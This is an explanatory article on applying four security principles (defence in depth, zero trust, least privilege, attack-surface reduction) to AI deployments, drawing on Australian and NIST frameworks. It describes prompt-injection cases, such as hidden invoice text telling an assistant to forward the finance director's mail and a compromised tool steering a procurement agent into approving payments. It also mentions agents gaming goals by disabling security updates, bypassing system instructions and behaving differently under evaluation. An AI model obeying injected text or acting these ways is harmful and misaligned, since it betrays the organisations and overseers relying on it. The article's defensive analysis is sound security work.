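# Defence in depth, zero trust, least privilege and reduced attack surface in securing AI deployments

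## What are the four principles, and what makes up an AI deployment?

An AI deployment is an AI model in use, together with its prompts, data sources, memory, tools, credentials and the computers it runs on. Securing one means stopping people, and the AI system itself, from reading, changing or breaking things without authorisation. Four principles from ordinary computer security guide much of this work: defence in depth, zero trust, least privilege and a reduced attack surface.

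Government agencies now recommend the four principles for AI, though official frameworks state some more plainly than others. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, makes the case for applying them. It argues that because AI systems run on software and hardware and exchange data over networks, organisations should protect them within their existing security frameworks and not treat AI security as a separate discipline. The agencies also acknowledge that agents, meaning AI systems that plan and take actions through tools with limited human intervention, are harder to secure than traditional systems.

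### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each user, program or agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The usual citation is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It uses an airline booking system as an example of divided authority. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline may want to withhold that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to a manager with the authority to decide.

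Saltzer had already listed the idea in August 1973, in *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, among the design principles of Multics, an early time-sharing system at MIT. The 1975 tutorial grew out of that article, according to *Security Design Principles* (2012). An informal note by Saltzer, *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (1973), credits David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency (NSA) with suggesting the idea. The note is dated February 1973, which may be a slip, because it is number 35 in its series and number 11, Saltzer's *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (1973), is dated one month later.

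Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that least privilege primarily limits the damage from an accident or error. That makes it relevant to AI agents, which can make mistakes even when no one is attacking them.

The same tutorial contains a companion rule, complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. This rule, too, was already in the Multics paper. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. For example, if a file's owner revokes a colleague's access while the colleague has the file open, a system that checks only when the file is opened will let the colleague keep reading.

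### Zero trust

Zero trust means checking each access request instead of granting it because of network location or past approval. To open the payroll files, a laptop on the office network has to meet the same requirements as a laptop in a café.

John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, set out the zero trust model in September 2010. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) criticised the old aim of building a network like a sweet with a hard shell and a soft centre, in which an attacker who gets through the shell can reach everything. Its main example was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. Cummings left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had set up went on downloading credit reports for a criminal gang until 2002, and the gang stole about 30,000 identities. Kindervag proposed securing access to every resource wherever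 the request comes from, adopting least privilege with strict access control, and inspecting and logging all traffic. Least privilege has therefore been part of zero trust from the start.

Ten years later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned the model into a reference architecture. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision. It compares the older arrangement to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and are then all trusted at the gates. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource, which shrinks the area where people are trusted merely for being there.

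The Australian Signals Directorate's *Foundations for modern defensible architecture* describes access decisions as depending on who is asking, why they need access now and for how long, where the request comes from and on what device, and how sensitive the data is. The outcome is approval, refusal, or approval with conditions such as a second login step.

The NIST text is somewhat inconsistent about how often access is decided. Its definition refers to decisions for each request, but under one of its tenets access is granted for each session, and trust may have been evaluated only "sometime recently". Complete mediation is stricter. The difference is small for a person who opens a few files in a session and larger for an agent that can send requests continuously.

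Rose and colleagues credit Kindervag with the term "zero trust" but trace the idea further back, to a US Defense Department strategy called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, an industry group that publicised the weakness of network perimeters in 2004. Kindervag's claim is to the security model, since Stephen Marsh had already used the words in a 1994 doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling on trust as a computational concept.

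### Reduced attack surface

An attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put something into a system, take something out or make it act. Reducing it means having fewer of these points. The standard example is a real operating system that does not install its web server until someone asks for it.

Howard (2003), in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, reasoned that nobody can predict tomorrow's vulnerabilities, but that attackers cannot exploit a feature that is not running. Michael Howard worked on Windows security at Microsoft. He listed 17 kinds of opening in Windows, among them open network sockets and enabled guest accounts, weighted each from 0.1 to 1.0 by the severity of the threat, and calculated a score for each version:

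| Version of Windows | Score without the web server | Score with the web server |
|---|---|---|
| Server 2003 | 173.9 | 188.8 |
| 2000 | none given (web server on by default) | 348.9 |
| NT 4 | 316.9 | 597.9 |

People who quote Howard's idea tend to leave out his caveats. The scores measure exposure, not flaws in the code, and are meaningful only for comparing similar products. A vendor could also manipulate them by routing many functions through a single counted opening. This last caveat is quite relevant to AI agents, because an agent with only one tool can still do a great deal if that tool runs any command on a computer.

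*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing) formalises the idea of an attack surface using three dimensions: the processes and data that an attacker wants to control or can use along the way, the channels and protocols that lead to them, and the access rights attached to them. Broader access rights mean a larger surface, so reducing the attack surface overlaps with least privilege. *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) develops the measure around a system's entry and exit points, which are the methods, channels and data items through which an attacker can send data in or get data out.

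In Howard's later article, *Attack Surface*, the reasoning behind all this is that most code will eventually fail, however good its quality, so designers should also reduce the amount of code running, untrusted users' access to it, and the privileges it runs with.

### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several overlapping safeguards, so that the failure of one does not compromise the system. An office might filter incoming email for malicious attachments, block unapproved programs on its laptops, and keep backups in case an attachment gets past both.

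The term "defence in depth" comes from the military, and people disagree about who brought it into computing. Teitler (2016), in *DeMISTIfying Infosec*, gives the common account that the NSA first applied the military strategy to network security. Bejtlich (2009), in *Response to the Möbius Defense*, rejects a version of this account in which the NSA invented the strategy in the 1970s. He argues that the strategy is thousands of years old, and that defenders applied it to military information before computers existed and to computers before the 1970s.

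The 1975 tutorial lends Bejtlich some support, because it describes defence in depth without using the term. Saltzer and Schroeder list redundant circuits and programmed cross-checks that maintain security when hardware or software fails as a technique already in use. They also recommend locks that need two separately held keys, so that no single accident or breach of trust is enough to compromise security. By 2003 Howard could call switching off a feature a "defense in depth mechanism" and expect programmers to understand. No founding text comparable to Kindervag's report has emerged, and the NSA is better described as a populariser than as the inventor.

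### How the principles differ

The four principles overlap but serve different purposes. For a payroll database, reducing the attack surface limits the places from which anyone can reach it. Least privilege limits who can read it and who can change it. Zero trust means checking the person and device behind each request before allowing it. Defence in depth means having other safeguards in place in case one fails.

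### One request through an AI deployment

An AI deployment includes more than a chat box, and its other parts are easiest to see by following a request. Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant to find the latest invoice from the company's printing supplier and tell the supplier when the company will pay.

Before the employee's message reaches the model, an ordinary program assembles a longer text that includes it. The program runs on a server or laptop, called the host. The text begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions about the assistant's job and limits. The program then adds descriptions of the available tools, which are functions or outside services the model can call, such as search, email or a database. It may also add notes from memory, which the deployment keeps between conversations, and retrieved data, such as passages that a search has found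 in the company's documents. The employee's message comes last. Everything has to fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once.

The model, a neural network trained to continue text, now outputs a tool call, a short structured piece of text that specifies the mailbox search and the words to look for. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so the surrounding program picks up the tool call and contacts the mail server. It sends a credential, such as a secret key or access token, to show that it is allowed to search. The server returns the invoice, the program adds the invoice's text to the context window, and the model runs again. The model and program repeat this process to look up the payment date in a database, and then to draft and send the email.

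Two features of this loop matter for security. First, the model's output is only a proposal until ordinary software acts on it, so a policy enforcement point fits naturally between the tool call and the tool. Second, the mail server identifies the requester only by the credential it receives. If the assistant uses one powerful credential for the whole company, the server cannot determine which employee a request is for. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of permissions that are too broad in this way: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

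### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The model receives the system prompt, the employee's message and the supplier's invoice as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and no mechanism inside the model enforces the boundaries. The markers' effect depends on what the model learned in training.

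Older software can keep commands separate from data. A program can send a database a command with blanks and supply the values separately, so that the database never executes a customer's name as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. Its developers also cannot tell it to ignore everything in a document that resembles an instruction, because a useful assistant has to act on what documents contain, such as "Payment due by 30 June" on an invoice.

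Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives through a document, a web page or a tool result. In the example, someone at the supplier could add a line of tiny white type to the invoice, telling the assistant to forward the finance director's last ten messages to an outside address. The Australian Signals Directorate describes phishing emails containing prompts that make an email-monitoring agent download malware, and notes that web search allows the same kind of attack.

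Howard and colleagues break a typical worm or virus attack into steps: the attacker sends an executable program inside a carrier such as an email, something on the target machine extracts the program, and an interpreter runs it. Defenders can interrupt any of those steps, for instance by refusing to run attachments. But when a language model processes the email, the body text can serve as the program and the model as the interpreter, so the attack needs no attachment that defenders could refuse to run.

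The agencies recommend ranking instructions by source and filtering inputs for malicious ones, but they describe input controls as a partial mitigation. Training and filters can make successful injections rarer, but they do not supply the missing boundary.

How much damage an injection can do depends on what the deployment can reach. In an older problem, known as the confused deputy, someone tricks a trusted program with wide access into using that access on their behalf. In a hypothetical case from the agencies' guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the logs look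 legitimate and nobody notices for some time.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that complete mediation requires a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request. In the procurement case, each payment request passes a check that correctly establishes that the agent sent it. But the check cannot establish whether the request began with a manager or a compromised tool, because both had fed text into the same context window.

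### Three sources of harm

An outside attacker has no rights in the deployment and must get in by stealing a credential, compromising a tool or planting text where an agent will read it.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in a shared computer system was that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user who exceeds their rights. The agencies give an AI example in which an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to company devices. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. This is another case of a confused deputy, though here the employee only had to ask, without using any hidden text.

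An agent can also do harm without anyone directing it to. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, where the agent meets the literal goal but defeats its purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, and may behave differently during evaluation.

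Safeguards differ in which of these cases they can stop. A filter for injected instructions won't catch the uptime case, because there are none in it. A login check keeps out strangers but not the employee, whose login is genuine. Removing the patching agent's permission to delete firewall logs prevents the deletion whether the instruction came from an attacker, an employee or the agent's own faulty plan. But the agent still has to alter system files to install patches, so removing that permission would make it useless.

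## What do the Essential Eight and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework say about the principles?

The Essential Eight is a list of mitigation strategies, not principles. These are practical measures, such as installing updates and keeping backups, that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) considers the most effective of a longer list. None of the eight is named after any of the four principles, but each serves at least one of them. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is a voluntary catalogue of security outcomes, such as containing an incident. Least privilege is the only one of the four principles named in these outcomes, and it appears in just one. ASD and NIST explain the principles more fully in other, less well-known documents.

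### The eight strategies

ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), which the agency updates regularly, sets requirements for each strategy at three levels, based on the skill of the attackers an organisation wants to keep out. Level One deals with attackers who use widely available tools on whatever victims they can find. Level Three deals with attackers who study one target and can get around even a strong login, for example by stealing the token that represents a logged-in user.

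The Essential Eight predates the surge in AI adoption and does not explicitly address AI systems, as GovTech Review's *Updating the Essential Eight for the age of artificial intelligence* points out. The last column of this table is therefore an interpretation, not official guidance.

| Strategy | Example of a Level One requirement | Main principle served | What it could mean for an AI deployment |
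|---|---|---|---|
| Patch applications | Fix critical flaws in online services within 48 hours | Reduced attack surface | Update the program around the model, and its tools, just as quickly |
| Patch operating systems | Replace operating systems that vendors no longer support | Reduced attack surface | Keep the host up to date, along with any isolated environment where an agent runs code |
| Multi-factor authentication | Ask users for two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone | Zero trust | Require it of people who use the assistant or approve its actions |
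| Restrict administrative privileges | Keep privileged accounts off email and the web unless explicitly authorised | Least privilege | Give agents ordinary accounts, and keep any privileged agent away from outside text |
| Application control | Run only approved programs on workstations | Reduced attack surface | Keep an allow list of the tools a model may call |
| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | Block macros in files from the internet | Reduced attack surface | Stop outside documents from triggering tool calls |
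| User application hardening | Stop users from changing browser security settings | Reduced attack surface | Turn off unused features, and stop users and agents from changing security settings |
| Regular backups | Stop ordinary accounts from changing or deleting backups | Defence in depth | Back up the data and memory an agent can change, and keep the agent out of the backups |

The rule about administrators carries over best to AI agents. People open malicious attachments, and the rule limits the damage by making sure they do so only from accounts with few privileges. Under the same rule, an agent that can reconfigure servers would never read incoming email or web pages, the usual carriers of indirect prompt injection. The patching agent described earlier could probably work this way, taking requests only from the IT team and patches only from a vetted store.

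An allow list of tools is easy to write, but like Howard's count of openings in Windows, it means little if one approved tool can run any command. Application control has the same weakness with ordinary software, because it restricts which programs may run but not what someone then uses them to do.

Multi-factor authentication suits people better than agents. It works because a thief who has stolen a password still lacks the owner's phone or fingerprint. An agent has neither. If its developers store both the password and the generator for one-time codes where the agent can use them, whoever takes over the agent gets both.

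Of the Essential Eight's controls, the one on macros fits language models worst. A macro is a small program stored inside a document. Microsoft Office can open the document with the macro switched off, but a language model has no such switch for instructions in an invoice it reads. The nearest equivalent is to restrict the software around the model, for instance by blocking outgoing email after the model has read an outside document. That would stop the planted line in the supplier's invoice from having any effect, but it would also stop the assistant from doing its job of replying to the supplier.

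### What the Essential Eight leaves out

ASD designed the Essential Eight for internet-connected IT networks, and warns that other measures may suit mobile devices and industrial equipment better. It calls the eight a minimum set that will not address every threat, and says even Level Three will not stop an attacker willing to spend enough time, money and effort. It refers organisations to its longer list of strategies and its Information Security Manual for further measures.

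ASD's advice on using the list reflects some defence in depth. Because the strategies complement each other, ASD advises organisations to bring all eight to the same level before taking any of them higher.

Every maturity level in the Essential Eight assumes a malicious actor, a limit that ASD does not state. The scale therefore does not cover an agent that disables security updates to keep a server running. Some of the strategies would still help. Backups, for example, can undo a mistake as well as an attack.

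The company that owns the procurement agent in the previous section could have met Level One for all eight strategies without preventing the attack. It could have patched its servers, blocked macros, put the agent on the list of approved programs and given its staff two-factor logins. Restricting administrative privileges might not have helped, because approving a payment takes ordinary business permissions, not an administrator's account. Even if the company counted the agent's access as privileged, Level One requires it to validate that access when someone first requests it, and the company did review the agent's permissions once, at deployment.

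### The replacement and the critics

ASD has started to replace the Essential Eight. In June 2026 Chris Horlyck, head of cyber security resilience at ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre, described the plan in iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. ASD would keep the Essential Eight alongside a new series called the Essentials, begin to deprecate it in probably 12 months and retire it in 24. Horlyck said agentic AI could become its own chapter.

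ASD launched the new series on 15 October 2026 with chapters on enterprise IT, operational technology (the computers that run industrial equipment) and cloud services. It lists an overview publication, *AI considerations within the Essentials*, beside the three chapters but has no chapter on agentic AI, which leaves organisations to consider AI as part of whichever environment it runs in. The October announcement gives no retirement date for the Essential Eight. ASD is maintaining both frameworks during the transition, and organisations with legal obligations under the Essential Eight must keep meeting them until their regulators say otherwise.

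According to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026), each chapter of the Essential Eight's replacement contains principles that describe outcomes, actions that achieve those outcomes, and domains, which are groups of business functions and assets with similar risks. Each domain gets its own maturity rating. A company could in theory give a separate rating to the systems its AI agents can reach, which the Essential Eight never encouraged.

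Critics of the Essential Eight have a fairly good case, and ASD now accepts much of it. Horlyck's main criticism is that ASD designed the Essential Eight for computers on an organisation's premises, when cloud computing was still young. Its controls are a poor fit for services where the provider handles part of the security. Any company that uses an AI model over the internet has the same problem, because it cannot patch the model and has no copy to back up.

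The requirements are also tied to particular products. Level One still includes disabling or removing Internet Explorer 11, which Microsoft retired in 2022. That is sensible for anyone who still has it, but product lists go out of date, and an equivalent list for AI tools would probably do so faster.

Another complaint is that ASD added countermeasures to the existing levels as attackers adopted new techniques, so an organisation could fall short of a level it had previously reached without its security getting any worse. Horlyck confirmed that this happened and said the Essentials would separate the controls from a fixed series of levels.

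Cornelius Mare, chief information security officer at Fortinet, told Information Age that the Essential Eight was "showing its age", gave a poor return on investment and included many controls that small businesses could not meet. Fortinet sells security products, so Mare has a commercial interest in organisations spending differently. Mare also said that clear guidance is valuable as a starting point, which is the best argument for the Essential Eight. Its requirements are concrete enough for a manager to check, such as whether the company blocks macros. Public bodies still have a poor record of complying with it, which auditors could establish only because the requirements were definite.

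The new framework may lose some of that clarity. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, the professional body that publishes Information Age, said the question used to be whether an organisation had ticked the box and is now whether its security works. Ralston called this a better question but warned that smaller companies will struggle to find assessors qualified to answer it. The society has an interest in demand for qualified people, but the concern seems right, and it is worse for AI because fewer assessors will have seen an agent fail.

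### Where Australian guidance brings the principles together

*Foundations for modern defensible architecture*, which ASD prepared with agencies from Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Czechia, covers all four principles. It sets out ten Foundations, or long-term goals for designing an organisation's systems, and describes each as contributing to defence in depth. The sixth is to reduce the attack surface so that defenders can concentrate better protection on the avenues of attack that remain. The whole document is organised around zero trust, for which ASD takes three rules from the US National Security Agency. The first, "never trust, always verify", includes giving every user, device, application and data flow only the least privilege it requires.

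Other Foundations cover what the principles depend on, such as a reliable inventory of assets and central management of identities. A security team cannot restrict an AI agent that a department has installed without the team's knowledge. ASD treats services and other software as having identities, along with people and devices, so an agent with its own identity fits the scheme.

ASD wrote the Foundations for architects of corporate IT systems whose users are the organisation's own staff, though it considers them applicable at a high level to any environment. ASD does not rank the Foundations, and it expects implementing them to take considerable time and money. In the meantime, it recommends hardening existing systems with measures such as the Essential Eight. The documents form three layers, with the broad principles of the Information Security Manual at the top, the Foundations in the middle,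 and the specific controls of the manual and the Essential Eight at the bottom. Horlyck named the Foundations a key influence on the Essentials, so the principles should be easier to find in the new series than in the old one.

The Information Security Manual (ISM) is ASD's large catalogue of security controls, and it is where Australia has put most of its specific requirements for AI. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* traces how they grew over three editions:

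- The December 2025 edition greatly expanded the set. It covered fine-grained permissions, role-based access, limits on the rate of requests and the use of resources, output filtering, checks on the integrity of models and training data, and system cards, which are documents describing what an AI system is and does.
- The March 2026 edition added a governance principle, GOV-08, that makes boards or executive committees responsible for keeping AI secure, controllable and under human supervision. It also added a control, ISM-2103, against training AI models on an organisation's data without the informed consent of the data's owners.
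- The June 2026 edition brought AI further into the manual's material on everyday security operations and secure software development.

Many of these ISM controls apply the old principles to a new kind of system. Fine-grained permissions and role-based access implement least privilege, and limiting an assistant to ten emails an hour reduces its blast radius, which is the damage it can do if someone hijacks it. The ISM also includes controls that only a system with a trained model needs, such as integrity checks on training data.

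### The CSF names one principle

NIST (2024) published version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework in February 2024. Its central part, the Core, divides security into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each function contains categories of specific outcomes. For example, the code PR.AA-05 refers to the fifth outcome in the identity and access category (AA) of the protect function (PR).

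PR.AA-05, the outcome that mentions least privilege, calls for organisations to define access permissions in a policy and to manage, enforce and review them. The permissions must "incorporate the principles of least privilege and separation of duties". Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone, as when one employee prepares a payment and another approves it.

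This outcome covers the procurement agent better than Level One does. It applies to all access permissions, not just administrators', and meeting it requires the organisation to keep managing and reviewing them. Separation of duties would have prevented the agent from both altering a contract and approving the payment under it. But the CSF does not prescribe how to achieve any outcome or how often to review permissions. An annual review might satisfy an assessor but could leave an agent acting with excessive permissions for up to a year.

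The Core does not name the other three principles, but it includes parts of them. The closest outcomes to a reduced attack surface are PR.PS-02, which covers removing software when the risk justifies it, and PR.PS-05, which covers preventing unauthorised software from being installed or run. For zero trust, PR.AA-03 calls for authenticating users, services and hardware, and PR.IR-01 calls for protecting networks from unauthorised access. Neither amounts to zero trust, because an organisation could achieve both with the older approach of a single checkpoint at the edge of the network.

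The Core reflects defence in depth only in its overall structure, which includes functions for detecting, responding and recovering because protection sometimes fails. None of its outcomes specifies overlapping safeguards, so a company with one login check, one monitoring tool and one set of backups could report progress under every function.

NIST keeps more specific advice in a separate online list of Implementation Examples. The list includes zero trust as a way to restrict access to the minimum necessary, under both PR.AA-05 and PR.IR-01. It includes least functionality, the rule that a system should offer only the capabilities it needs, under PR.PS-01, the outcome on managing configurations. Least functionality is closely related to attack-surface reduction and had its own outcome in version 1.1 of the CSF, but version 2.0 moved it to the examples. NIST describes the examples as illustrations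 and not as a baseline of required actions, so an organisation can use the Core faithfully and treat zero trust as optional.

NIST states that the CSF's functions, categories and outcomes apply to AI systems as well as to cloud and mobile technology. An AI assistant would presumably count as one of the services whose identities and credentials the organisation should manage under PR.AA-01. On that reading, the assistant with one powerful credential for the whole company already falls short of the CSF, though the text is not specific enough to prove this to a developer who disagrees.

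### The draft profile for AI

NIST has been working on more specific guidance. In December 2025 it released a draft Community Profile for AI, IR 8596, known as the Cyber AI Profile. A Community Profile is a selection of CSF outcomes for organisations that share a sector, technology or threat. The draft proposes a priority for each of the Core's outcomes, which NIST had deliberately left unranked.

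The project covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defence that uses AI. Only the first concerns AI deployments. A company that buys an AI tool to spot intruders improves its defence, but may also make its AI systems harder to secure, because it has given another one access to its network.

The profile is unfinished. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page lists the project's status as reviewing comments. The public comment period has closed, and three online working sessions took place in April and May 2026, the last on the profile's usability.

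The "SI" in the page's title stands for "Super Intelligence", which has replaced "artificial intelligence" in NIST's description of the project, although the draft keeps its original title. The new name is misleading because superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, while NIST uses "Generative SI" to describe ordinary generative models, which produce text, images and other data. The project's three subjects have not changed, and the profile is not limited to more advanced technology that organisations have yet to buy.

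A second NIST project deals with individual controls. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay adapts a selection of them to a particular kind of system. In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper proposing overlays for AI, including separate ones for single agents and for systems of several agents. A developer who can't tell from the CSF how to apply least privilege to an agent should find the answer in an overlay.

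### Existing frameworks or new ones?

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), six agencies from five countries say organisations should secure AI within their existing frameworks. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* summarises the approach of ASD and its overseas partners as starting small and widening an agent's access only as trust builds.

The case for this position is partly technical. In guidance from the same month on using AI in cyber security, ASD (2026) lists three ways a poorly designed AI system opens new paths for attackers: excessive access, reliance on untrusted inputs, and automated actions without adequate safeguards. Least privilege directly addresses the first and limits the harm from the other two.

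It is also partly practical. Existing frameworks come with budgets, staff and legal force. If AI security had a separate framework, a company might give it to the team that builds the AI, while the team that manages passwords and networks carried on as before. The procurement agent failed at the point where those two teams would need to talk to each other.

The Australian government has taken a similar position on attackers who use AI. In an advisory reported in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the Department of Home Affairs directs government bodies to the Essential Eight and the ISM, and tells them they do not need the most advanced models to stay protected. Faster attacks on ordinary computers are a good reason to patch those computers faster, but they are weak evidence that patching and backups are enough to protect an AI agent.

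A month after the joint guidance appeared, Horlyck argued for separate treatment on the grounds that agents are "non-person entities" with their own identity and access requirements, and that prompt injection differs enough from the threats conventional controls address to justify its own guidance. ASD has therefore argued on both sides. It co-wrote guidance against treating AI security as a separate discipline, considered a separate chapter for agents, and then launched the Essentials without one. It has also continued to publish separate advice on agents, including a publication on the agentic AI harness, the software around a model that turns its output into actions.

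These positions are closer than they sound. Horlyck did not suggest abandoning the old controls, and the six agencies' guidance contains measures that no older framework has, such as ranking instructions by their source. GovTech Review's article proposes a compromise: ASD would keep the Essential Eight's categories and add AI controls to them. NIST's draft profile does something similar with the CSF. NIST's separate AI Risk Management Framework covers many risks besides security and recommends that organisations manage AI risks alongside financial, privacy and other risks.

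The remaining dispute is over how much new text the existing frameworks need, which differs by control. Patching the server that hosts a model needs no new guidance, and backups need only a reminder to include the agent's memory. Access permissions need examples, because PR.AA-05 already contains the right rule but developers may not realise that it applies to an agent. The largest gap concerns which text an agent may treat as an instruction. None of the Essential Eight strategies or CSF Core outcomes covers this, because both frameworks could assume that a document would not give instructions to the software that opened it unless it contained a program.

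## What does least privilege require of an AI system?

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a procurement agent that had far more access than any one purchase required. An attacker who compromised a minor tool in the agent's workflow gained all of that access. Other agents had come to trust the procurement agent's actions, so the damage could spread to them too. Least privilege would have given the attacker much less access, though it would not have protected the minor tool itself.

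### Excess privilege

An agent's excess permissions are the ones it holds but does not need for its current task. An attacker who hijacks the agent can use all of its permissions, so the excess ones add to the possible damage without helping with the task.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, consider a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in repositories. If the user logs in with an older type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two tools, both read-only. For a user with 50 repositories, the token would allow about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, when the task needs two. A malicious instruction in a public repository reportedly led one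 agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A read-only token limited to that public repository would have prevented this.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) scores excess permissions by risk, whereas a simple count would treat reading a calendar as equal to deleting a database. It gives each of 15 workplace permissions a weight of 1, 2 or 3 and adds up the weights of the excess ones. The weights of all 15 permissions total 31.

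N is defined for each task, not for each agent. *SkillScope* (2026), a paper on agent skills (packaged instructions and code), treats the same action as legitimate in one task and excessive in another. The office assistant needs to send email to tell a supplier the payment date, but not to summarise the invoice. A single review at deployment, like the one the procurement agent had, can only compare G with everything the agent might have to do.

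### Why the needed permissions are hard to list

A developer can work out which privileges an ordinary script needs by reading its code, but developers often don't. Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. Working out what an agent needs is harder, because nobody has written down its steps in advance.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent needs only to search for that email. But the list asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted to Slack, a messaging service, so the agent now legitimately needs permission to read other emails and post messages. One of those emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Alice's request and the attack both arrive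 as text in an email, and both require permissions that the user never mentioned.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) sorts tasks by how much the user leaves open. "Pay the printer £400 into this account" specifies the action, the amount and the account. "Pay the attached bill" specifies the action, but the amount and the account come from the bill. "Do what Alice's email asks" leaves the action open too. Attacks succeeded much more often when users left the action open, and Ma and colleagues note that people usually delegate without spelling out the details.

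For some tasks, no set of permissions is right, because safety depends on the order of the actions. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is diagnosing a failed software release. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed version of the program and to direct customers' traffic to whichever version is selected. If it selects an unreviewed version and then immediately directs traffic to it, customers get unreviewed code. A list of permitted actions cannot prevent this without also blocking the safe sequence, which uses the same two actions with a review in between.

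Zhu and Wang propose making the agent submit each change of plan to outside software, which compares it with the task the user approved. In tests, the software let through no forbidden outcomes in the 48 cases where the plan had drifted, and the agent completed all 48 harmless cases. The tasks came from small domains where every action and rule was formally defined, unlike the work in most offices.

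Another approach is to find N by experiment. *PRISM* (2026) describes withholding tools from an agent to see whether it can still complete the task. Forty tools have about a trillion possible subsets, so PRISM trains a model to estimate the results for untested subsets. This should suit recurring tasks that someone can safely rehearse.

Relying on an agent to restrain itself works poorly. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), agents do this more often after failed attempts, and an instruction to follow least privilege then helps only a little. Labelling each tool with its privilege level reduced the problem in every model that measurably had it. But labels are only advisory,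 so a hijacked agent can ignore them.

### Narrowing an agent's access

The agencies recommend dividing the work among agents with separate roles, which they call Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator. In the procurement case, a reader could open invoices and supplier emails but change nothing. An actuator could enter payments without receiving a supplier's text, and an orchestrator could assign the work without access to either system. The reader should pass on only a supplier number and an amount, because free text may contain an injected instruction.

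Each role gets permissions limited by resource, operation and time. Instead of general access to payments, for example, a role might get permission to propose a payment against one contract until the end of the afternoon. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides these limits more finely, covering which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires the tool, what recipient or amount the agent may enter, how much of the result goes back to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. The limit on results is easy to overlook, but a mailbox search that returns whole messages gives the model far more to leak than one that returns only invoice numbers.

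Credentials should expire when the job ends. The agencies advise replacing long-lived secrets with temporary ones and withdrawing extra rights as soon as a sub-task finishes, so that anyone who steals a token has little time to use it. But text the agent has read stays in its context window after it loses permission to read it. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose keeping a record for the whole session. Under their rule, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things, even if the agent has since given up one of the permissions involved.

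An agent must also be unable to change its own permissions. If the procurement agent could edit roles in the finance system, every permission in that system would in effect belong to G, because an attacker could instruct the agent to add any that were missing. The agent could get the same result by creating a second agent with wider access, so the agencies want every delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

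### What user, agent and task all permit

A narrow agent can still be a confused deputy if it does things for people who could not do them themselves. The remedy is to allow an action only when the user, the agent and the task all permit it:

allowed = U ∩ A ∩ T

U is what the person may do, A is the most the agent may ever do, and T is what the task requires. Suppose a purchasing clerk tells the procurement agent to check the June invoice against the contract, update the supplier's bank details if they have changed, and pay the bill.

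| Permission | User (clerk) | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoices.read | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| contracts.read | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| payments.propose | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| payments.approve | no | yes | yes | refused |
| suppliers.edit | yes | no | yes | refused |
| email.send | yes | yes | no | refused |
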